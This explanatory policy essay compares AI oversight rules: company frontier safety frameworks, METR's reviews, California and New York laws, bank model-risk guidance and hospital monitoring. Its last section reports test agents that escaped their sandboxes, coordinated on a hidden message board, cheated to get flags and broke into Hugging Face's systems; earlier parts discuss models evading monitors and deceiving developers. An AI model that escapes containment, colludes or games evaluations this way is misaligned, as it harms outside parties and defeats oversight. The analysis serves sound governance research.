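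The difference between plans and recommendations matters most for the security of model weights. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly level 4 on a security scale from RAND, a US research organisation. The levels describe how strong an attacker the defences should withstand. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, but does not promise to reach level 4.

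The safeguards on public use are more concrete, but they can fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's latest assessment, describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had missed in its filters for chemical and biological risks. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its earlier risk rating for that category. A threshold can therefore trigger the right safeguard without ensuring that the safeguard has no gaps.

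Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI use, in which it would keep central logs of all critical AI-development activities and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. This would greatly increase coverage, but the policy does not define "critical", so an agent that books rooms for Anthropic's researchers might fall outside the plan even if it can open their files. The policy also does not set a maximum delay before review, specify how many of the logs people should read, or require monitors that can block an action.

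Unlike a pure capability rule, Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI takes access into account. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting on their own and in secret. This comes close to measuring how much harm a system is in a position to do. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors, and later in government and other high-stakes settings. However, the safeguard it triggers in Anthropic's own plan is disclosure, while access restrictions and monitoring appear among the recommendations to the industry.

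The threshold for automated research is defined more mathematically. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration is likely. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computation each year and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, two years of progress fit into one, and the gain is 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the rate, because progress also depends on other inputs, such as computing power.

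### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations in May 2026, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's framework tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to speed up AI research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI studies other possible dangers as research categories, without attaching the same safeguards.

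These tests keep the list short, but because they require a danger to be measurable, OpenAI can't fully track one until somebody has worked out how to measure it. No test of the model alone will measure the access an employer gives an agent.

Each area has two levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development too. The August announcement about Astra concerned the Critical level, so it raised questions about OpenAI's work on the model as well as its release.

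OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework includes security controls for model weights and safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, calls the coverage of misalignment during internal use a great improvement on the previous version, but finds the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It also argues that the framework is a weak commitment because the safeguards sections generally do not state how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

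That objection applies to oversight intensity. Unless somebody sets a standard, a company that must have "monitoring" can comply with a monitor that catches nine attacks in ten or one that catches one in ten. After July 2026, OpenAI adopted a separate rule on monitoring its own agents, following incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, and this was still the latest version on its website at the end of July. The framework has critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation and for machine-learning research. Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked" levels, which cover models that could do significant but not severe harm.

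Google DeepMind recommends a security standard for model weights at its critical levels. For misuse, the standard is RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It rises to level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and to level 4 for one that can do the work of any Google team improving AI. The company can accept weaker security if competitors protect similar models less well, since a thief could then steal the same capability elsewhere. It can also accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

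Google DeepMind bases its limits on public release on a review of the risk that remains after safeguards. Before releasing a model at a critical level, the company must also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that it has reduced severe risk to an acceptable level. It can use a model internally without that review if the model reaches only a misuse level. The company considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own employees.

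For machine-learning research and misalignment, the framework also covers "high-risk internal deployments". These are uses by Google employees, such as building internal security systems or automating AI research, that could enable severe threats. One tracked capability level describes a model that understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out a significant loss of human control. Once a model reaches this level, the company periodically assesses the risk. If it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning in high-risk deployments.

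The capability rule therefore also contains a tier based on use, because a model that crosses the threshold gets closer attention only for some internal jobs. Suppose Google used the same model internally to write security software and to schedule meetings. The security work would count as high-risk, but the scheduling probably would not, even if the scheduling agent inherited a manager's access to the security team's files. The framework gives examples of high-risk uses but no rule that accounts for an agent's permissions.

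*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, describes the tracked levels as an improvement but the governance section as thin. Google DeepMind still mainly uses its own judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a level and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

| Safeguard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | Existing controls, plus research towards much stronger ones | Security controls at the High level | RAND level 2 with additions, rising to 3 and 4 |
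| Limits on public release | Filters and controlled exemptions | Adequate safeguards before release | Review of remaining risk, with a safety case at critical levels |
| Monitoring of internal use | Logs of critical AI development | Safeguards against misaligned models | Possible monitoring of high-risk internal uses |
| Main settings left open | Ordinary office work, speed of review, power to block | How well a safeguard must work | Internal uses not considered high-risk |

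Like the AI Act, none of the three policies sets a minimum level of monitoring for the office assistant in the earlier example.

### METR's review and the argument from limited capability

Anthropic publishes an assessment of the risks from its models every three to six months. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), raised the rating for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the security commentary on it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, then reviewed that part of the assessment.

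In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's conclusions in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but they believed the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

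Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They had enough information to judge the written argument but could not independently examine the monitoring system.

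Anthropic's own argument also begins with limited capability. The company first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm while hiding it. It also assesses how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if a model had an unknown form of misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere. It lists as a limitation of the argument that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

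A simple calculation shows why this matters as models improve. For a model to cause harm unnoticed, it must attempt something harmful, be able to carry it out, and get past the monitors:

chance of undetected harm = chance of an attempt × chance the model is able × chance the monitors miss it

Suppose that over some period the chance of an attempt to cause harm is 1%, the chance that the model can carry it out is 1%, and the monitors miss half of such attempts. The chance of undetected harm is then 0.005%. If a later model could carry out such an attempt half the time, and nothing else changed, the chance would rise fiftyfold to 0.25%. To bring it back down through monitoring alone, the company would have to cut the share that the monitors miss from 50% to 1%.

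These figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown. The calculation also overstates the monitors' effectiveness, because a model that is better at harmful tasks will probably be better at evading them too. But it explains how METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion while finding much of the supporting evidence weak. Mediocre monitoring makes little difference to the total when a model can't do much harm, but once it can, the total depends almost entirely on the monitors and the model's propensity to cause harm.

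Anthropic recognised part of this problem in April. While developing Claude Mythos Preview, the company found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that the errors posed no significant danger with that model, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. It also could not rely on restricted access, because the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that Anthropic was assessing.

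Oversight therefore needs to improve before a model becomes dangerous. A company needs time to build its monitors, find gaps in their coverage and measure how often they miss attacks. It also needs results from models that it can still trust to be too weak to cheat. The threshold works best as a deadline for finishing this work. If the company starts only after a model crosses the threshold, the model will be in use before the monitors are proven.

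The argument allows the level of monitoring to vary. Even a highly capable agent can pose little risk if its access is limited, as long as the company can show that it is.

### When a company can no longer rule out a threshold

A capability threshold becomes harder to apply as a company's tests become less informative, as happened with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Its best tests have since reached their ceiling, according to the security commentary on the August report. When models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer distinguish a very good model from a better one.

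In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

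Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The July version of the policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

A model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable" under the policy. If a risk report covers such a model and redacts important information, Anthropic must have at least one outside organisation review the full argument and publish its opinion. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The plan for comprehensive internal logs also applies once a model crosses the threshold. More capable models therefore lead to more oversight by Anthropic and more outside scrutiny of the company.

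Greater access to company data can give reviewers a better basis for their judgement but leave readers less able to check it. METR had extensive access to unpublished data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In October METR had worked with much less information and no redactions.

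Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. A developer can report good results on alignment tests, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether training improved the model's behaviour or just taught it to do well on the tests. An auditor can check that a company followed its procedures without learning whether the model is safe.

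### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Company policies are voluntary, and companies can rewrite them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. State law requires some of the same practices and uses training computation to determine which models it covers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model with 400 billion parameters would reach this level with about 42 trillion training tokens. Developers must also count computation from later training, such as fine-tuning a model for a particular purpose.

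SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess whether a model has reached them, reduce the risks and secure unreleased weights. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how much monitoring they should trigger, so the state can enforce a company's framework but cannot require a stricter one.

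The law requires the developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its frontier models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer must therefore consider agents it uses only internally, but the law doesn't require it to monitor any particular share of their work.

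SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

Frontier developers of any size must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

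- Somebody gains access to, changes or steals the weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

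Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The last item on the list is the most relevant to oversight because it does not require injury. But a developer can only report deception it notices. A company that monitors thoroughly will find more incidents than one that hardly monitors, so the number of reports is a poor guide to which company's models are safer.

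New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law but gives developers much less time to report incidents. An earlier version identified large developers by their spending on training, while the amended law uses their revenue.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations |
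| Large developers | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The model behind the office assistant took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so neither state law covers it. If the vendor switched to a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, both laws would apply to that model's developer, which would have to report critical safety incidents and, if large enough, publish a framework. The software company that gives the assistant its access would still have no duties under either law. Deleting a shared drive would not be a critical safety incident unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes or the deletion led to catastrophic harm.

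### Whether tests and training computation identify dangerous models

A capability rule depends on correctly identifying the models that need safeguards. Tests can show that a model has an ability, but a model may fail despite having it because testers asked in the wrong way, allowed too little time or withheld useful tools. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that this had led it to seriously underestimate the models' abilities. A model that recognises a test might also hold back deliberately.

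Companies can reduce the error by giving models better tools and more computation during tests, as Google DeepMind aims to do, and by setting alerts well below the dangerous level. Since 2024, Anthropic has required a positive case that a model is far from a threshold, which puts the burden of proof on the company. To judge a model's ability to do AI research, both companies can also check whether their own work has sped up. A model can't easily fake this evidence in a test, but the companies get it only after people have been using the model.

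However, if "we cannot rule it out" is enough to trigger safeguards, nearly every new model will trigger them as models reach the maximum scores on tests. This may be acceptable for securing weights, since one set of defences can protect many models, but for monitoring it means more activity to review with no guidance on which deployments to review first. Better tests would only partly help, because they do not measure what a model can access in a given deployment.

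Laws use training computation partly to avoid arguments over test results. But computation measures the resources used to train a model rather than what the model can do. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the relationship between computation and capability changes as developers find more efficient methods. If a new method cuts the computation needed for some ability to a fifth, a model that would have taken 2 × 10^26 operations takes 4 × 10^25 and falls outside both state laws, even though it is no less capable.

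Toh and Jain would keep computation as a first screen and use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which models need the strictest controls. This is reasonable because computation is a crude measure, good enough for deciding which developers a regulator should question first but not for concluding that the others are safe. SB 53 also provides a way to update its computation threshold. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, though the legislature would have to act on its advice.

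### Small and open models below the line

Even a well-chosen compute threshold leaves out most of the models that people use. Matias and Zhang (2026) make this argument against the RAISE Act in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab. They argue that rules based on computation cannot account for agents, and that better criteria would include a system's autonomy, deployment context and tools. They report that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

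Models below the threshold can also support serious misuse. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power self-spreading malware.

Many small models pose a separate problem for oversight because they have open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them. A developer that serves its model over the internet can monitor requests, cut off a user or withdraw the model. As Toh and Jain explain, it can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. It may not know that the copy exists.

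The developer's safety tests also lose much of their value because other people can retrain the model, combine it with another or connect it to new tools. Toh and Jain cite experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety training for less than $200. A law can require the original developer to test the model before release, but the results don't reliably predict how a modified copy will behave. Raising or lowering the compute threshold would not change this.

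Defenders of thresholds can reply that the laws target catastrophes and that the most capable models are the most likely to cause one. New York and California would have trouble supervising thousands of small developers, many of them students or volunteers. Strict duties might also discourage open models, which let people examine how a model works, keep sensitive data on their own machines and depend less on a few large companies. A regulator that received a report of every mistake by an agent could easily overlook the serious ones.

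This is a good reason not to make every developer write a frontier safety framework, but a weaker reason to exempt all small models from incident reporting. The harm from a small model with an administrator's password comes mostly from the password, so the organisation that gave the model that password is usually better placed than the developer to notice and report what went wrong. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to those that adapt and deploy it. A hospital could then report a failure by an agent built on an open model even if the model's developer never heard about it.

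Such a system would need a clear definition of a reportable incident. Matias and Zhang note that no standards exist for AI incidents or for analysing them afterwards. They also argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend infrastructure that makes reports easier to file and strong rules on conflicts of interest. A reporting threshold based on actual damage or unauthorised access would limit the number of reports without exempting an agent because its model was cheap to train. Incidents that nobody noticed would still go unreported, and many small deployments are not monitored.

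## Monitoring by use in banks and by shared ability in hospitals

Banks relied on small models for important work long before language models existed. A formula with a handful of inputs can set the interest rate on thousands of loans, yet it would fall below any threshold for training computation. Bank supervisors therefore advise banks to check a model more closely when more depends on its output, which scales oversight with stakes. Hospitals have traditionally monitored each model for the task it performs, but some researchers argue that this approach does not suit language models.

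### How banks decide which models to check closely

In April 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of banks' models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank considers both a model's inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk depends on the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. Materiality depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's decisions. The bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and a model that helps it meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally counts as riskier than one that does neither.

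Suppose two banks buy the same model for predicting which borrowers will default. One uses it to approve $4 billion of mortgages, and the other to choose which customers receive a leaflet about mortgages. The model's inherent risk is about the same at both banks, but the first bank's use is far more material. That bank should have independent experts test the model thoroughly, normally before its first use, and should then regularly compare predicted defaults with actual ones. The bank sending leaflets may only need to list the model, track its performance and watch for changes that would make it more important, such as loan officers starting to consult its predictions.

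Even an immaterial model therefore gets some monitoring, unlike a minimal-risk system under the AI Act. Exposure also accounts for volume. A credit-scoring system for people is high-risk under the AI Act whether it scores ten applicants a year or ten million, but a bank would treat the two very differently. In the two-term model of expected harm, inherent risk roughly corresponds to the chance of a task error, and exposure roughly matches the task stakes multiplied by the number of runs. Materiality and inherent risk together cover most of the first term.

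The US guidance is non-binding and mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law.

### Why a simple model can rank high

The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), a draft from June, gives the example of a spreadsheet that calculates loan prices. The lender should treat the spreadsheet as a model if it takes in a borrower's credit score and collateral, applies a grid of interest rates and produces the rate that the borrower pays, even though the lender might regard it as a basic mathematical tool.

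Suppose a lender uses this spreadsheet to price $2 billion of loans, and an employee enters a margin that is 0.1 percentage points too low. The lender loses $2 million in interest a year. The spreadsheet's simplicity makes the mistake easier to find if someone looks, but it doesn't reduce the loss.

The Reserve Bank of India wants lenders to sort models into risk tiers by materiality, complexity and other relevant factors. Its draft leaves the formula to lenders but warns that low complexity should not pull a highly material model down too far. Averaging the scores could do this. If the spreadsheet scores 5 out of 5 for materiality and 1 for complexity, its average is only 3. The lender could use the higher score instead, but then a complicated model with almost no influence would also get a 5. Another option is to use the average but never go more than one point below the materiality score.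 The spreadsheet would then get a 4, and a complicated model with a materiality of 1 would get a 3.

A model's tier helps determine how often and how thoroughly a lender validates it, how closely the lender monitors it and who must approve its use. The risk management committee of the lender's board must approve the use of any model in the highest tier.

The same spreadsheet would probably fall outside the US guidance, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. US banks are still supposed to choose suitable controls for such tools under their general risk management. But banks consider a tool's materiality under the guidance only if the tool is complex enough to count as a model, so a simple tool can be excluded even if it is material. The Indian draft avoids this by covering any tool whose use materially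 affects business decisions, whether or not the lender calls it a model.

The Reserve Bank of India issued its guidance on 3 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). As in the draft, tiers reflect materiality and complexity, high-risk models need the committee's approval, and lenders should review each model's tier at least once a year.

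### AI agents under the bank rules

The US guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the Federal Reserve describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) reported in April that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of such models. This was still only a plan in July, according to the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). For now, US banks must decide for themselves how closely to monitor an agent.

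Under the Reserve Bank of India's draft, lenders assigning a tier to an AI model should consider how much they rely on its output and how much autonomy they give it in making decisions. People should be able to override, suspend or switch off the model, and should periodically review its output for anomalies. The Reserve Bank also recognises that human reviewers may trust a machine too readily or become tired of making decisions.

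Some of the Indian safeguards apply to models in every tier. Lenders should validate models from outside suppliers themselves, even if the supplier has already certified them, and the board's risk committee should give these models extra oversight. This is a sensible addition to a stakes rule, because a supplier can change a model without the lender knowing exactly what has changed.

Suppose a bank in India gives its managers a calendar agent with the broad access described earlier. Hardly any business decision depends on how the agent schedules meetings, so its materiality is low, and the bank might conclude that it is not a model at all. Autonomy would not necessarily raise its tier, because the draft refers to autonomy in decision-making rather than access to files. The draft does call for controls on AI models' connections to outside systems, and its list of tiering factors is open-ended,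 so a bank could add access as a factor, but it would have to do so on its own initiative.

### Why one general model complicates monitoring by task

The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess their models together as well as individually, because models that share data, assumptions or methods can fail at the same time. Hospitals that use language models have a stronger version of this problem, since they may use one model for many tasks.

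In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), from Boston-area universities and hospitals, propose that hospitals monitor such tasks in groups. They begin with how hospitals monitor traditional models. A traditional model learns one task from a limited group of patients, such as predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from one hospital's records. Its accuracy falls as patients and outcomes change, so it makes sense for the hospital to watch each model for this expected decline.

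A general language model did not learn one clinical task from one group of patients, so hospitals cannot assume that it will decline in the same way. Kellogg and colleagues expect its performance to vary with the wording of prompts, changes in medical knowledge and the setting where people use it. A weakness in the model can affect every task that relies on the model but cause only a few errors in each, which a team monitoring a single task may reasonably attribute to chance. Monitoring every task separately also becomes impractical as staff find more uses for the model.

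The researchers would therefore group tasks that use the same model and draw on the same ability. They list eight abilities: summarising, extracting information, classifying, answering questions and supporting decisions, simplifying text, translating, retrieving documents, and checking other models' work. Hospitals would monitor accuracy for all eight and pay particular attention to reasoning when a model answers questions or retrieves documents. A task can belong to more than one group. Writing discharge instructions, for example, involves summarising a hospital stay and simplifying medical language.

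### Two meanings of "capability"

Kellogg and colleagues call their proposal "capability-based monitoring", but they use "capability" to mean a kind of ability, such as summarising. AI companies and lawmakers who set capability thresholds use the word to mean how powerful a model is. A hospital that followed the proposal would group its summarising tasks regardless of how powerful the models behind them were, and would not monitor a model more closely because it was more powerful.

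Under the proposal, a hospital would monitor groups of tasks instead of single tasks. It would still have to choose how much to monitor, and could check one summary in ten or one in a thousand under either arrangement. The proposal therefore doesn't support a capability rule over a stakes rule, although its name might suggest otherwise.

Kellogg and colleagues still base monitoring on stakes for the most dangerous tasks. They think hospitals should continue to individually monitor very high-risk uses, such as a model that recommends treatments without a person checking them, but they expect only a minority of hospital uses to need this. The AI Act similarly requires monitoring for each high-risk system, including some medical devices.

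### How pooling reveals a shared fault

To illustrate the proposal, Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a language model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from conversations with patients and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally notice missing information in each task, but they have to combine the reports to see that the model leaves things out when its input is too long. The hospital then adds a step that shortens the input, which fixes the problem in all three tasks.

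The researchers do not give error counts, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose reviewers check 200 documents from each task every month and normally find a serious omission in 2 of the 200, or 1%. One month, they find serious omissions in 5 documents from each task.

If errors occur independently and at a steady average rate, the number of errors follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events. When the expected number is 2, the chance of seeing 5 or more is:

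1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 + 2/3) = 1 − 7e⁻² ≈ 5.3%

The five terms in brackets correspond to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 errors. A result with a 5.3% chance is weak evidence of a fault. If the hospital monitored 40 tasks that were all working normally, about two of them would produce a result this unusual every month. Investigating each one would waste a lot of time.

Across the three tasks, however, the reviewers expected 6 omissions and found 15. When 6 are expected, the chance of 15 or more is about 0.14%, or roughly once in 700 months. The hospital can discover this by adding up the results it already has, without reviewing any more documents.

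Pooling can also hide a fault confined to one task. For example, a badly written prompt might cause 7 omissions in the discharge instructions while the other two tasks have their usual 2 each.

| Situation | What the hospital counts | Expected | Found | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in all three tasks | Each task separately | 2 | 5 | 5.3% |
| Fault in all three tasks | All three together | 6 | 15 | 0.14% |
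| Fault in discharge instructions only | Discharge instructions | 2 | 7 | 0.45% |
| Fault in discharge instructions only | All three together | 6 | 11 | 4.3% |

If the hospital investigates only results that had less than a 1% chance of occurring, pooling results across tasks catches the shared fault but misses the one in the discharge instructions, while monitoring each task separately catches the fault in the discharge instructions but misses the shared one. The hospital can do both with the same reviews, though this will produce a few more false alarms.

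The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows the normal error rate and that reviewers apply the same standard every month. If reviewers became stricter, the error count would rise even though the model had not changed. The hospital must also choose its groups of tasks in advance, because anyone who tries enough combinations will find one that looks alarming by chance.

The most doubtful assumption is that errors are independent. One patient with an unusually long record may need a summary, a note and discharge instructions, and the model may omit something from all three. In the extreme case, every such patient causes an error in each task, so the 15 omissions come from only 5 patients, when the hospital would normally expect 2. The chance of 5 or more is 5.3%, so pooling the tasks has added no evidence. The hospital could avoid this mistake by counting affected patients rather than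 errors.

### What the proposal would require

Kellogg and colleagues offer a framework and a hypothetical example, and no published study appears to have tested their proposal yet. A hospital could test it by running both kinds of monitoring on the same documents and comparing how many real faults each one found, how soon, and with how many false alarms. The calculation above shows that pooling can help in principle, but the benefit in practice depends on how often hospital tasks share faults, which nobody seems to have measured.

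The proposal also requires a hospital to keep a central log of which model and ability each task uses. Some staff may write prompts for their own use without telling anyone, so errors in that work would not be counted. Kellogg and colleagues suggest rewarding people who report these uses, for example by helping them build their tools into the hospital's record system.

Reviewing enough documents would be expensive. The researchers suggest automated screening with human review of flagged cases, but the screening models can also make mistakes, so people would have to check their results periodically. Suppliers may also update a model without notice, so a hospital that finds a fault in one model should check related ones.

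Once the hospital finds a fault, someone has to be responsible for diagnosing it, and the same remedy may not work for every task in the group. The hospital might also struggle to switch the model off, even if it has the authority to, because doctors who have stopped writing their own summaries may have become slow or unreliable at it. Kellogg and colleagues therefore recommend that staff regularly practise important tasks without AI. The Reserve Bank of India similarly wants lenders to plan for a model's failure, including by having people take over its work.

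Most of the measures that Kellogg and colleagues propose assess the quality of a model's output. An assistant that used a doctor's login to open records it did not need could still write accurate, readable summaries, and pooling its errors would not reveal this misuse. They also propose tracking how much text the model processes and how long each request takes, which they suggest could indicate a change in its behaviour. A sudden increase might lead someone to investigate, but only if the assistant opened enough extra records to stand out.

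## Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that agents taking cybersecurity tests had acted against real organisations or people who had no part in the tests. All three specialise in AI and had some monitoring, but little of it tracked the agents' reasoning and actions during the tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack so it can decide which safeguards they need. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. In July 2026 OpenAI gave the test to GPT-5.6 Sol and to a research model that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the research model was comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent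 and to work with other agents.

Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline. Some of them used a shared internal service as a message board to trade discoveries and divide up work. Between 8 and 13 July, agents got around the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained credentials and some private data.

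METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. The 1,200 sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack.

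Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Most had already obtained their flags by cheating, and they believed the scoring software would check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Before the incident, there were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them reason. A company could use both facts to decide which runs to watch, but neither a stakes rule nor a capability rule takes them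 into account.

### Seven weeks of warning signs

OpenAI has published a detailed chronology. Agents had been communicating in this way since May, during training runs for new models. Both staff and security software noticed some of the activity.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
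| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and started a new message board | Nothing until 19 July |
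| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Nothing until 19 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the intrusion on 20 July |

The alert that led OpenAI to discover its role came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face started and three days after Hugging Face announced it. The alert was partly luck, because agents had triggered it by attacking OpenAI's own research systems in a separate attack. Without that attack, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, which had already found one of OpenAI's hostnames in its investigation.

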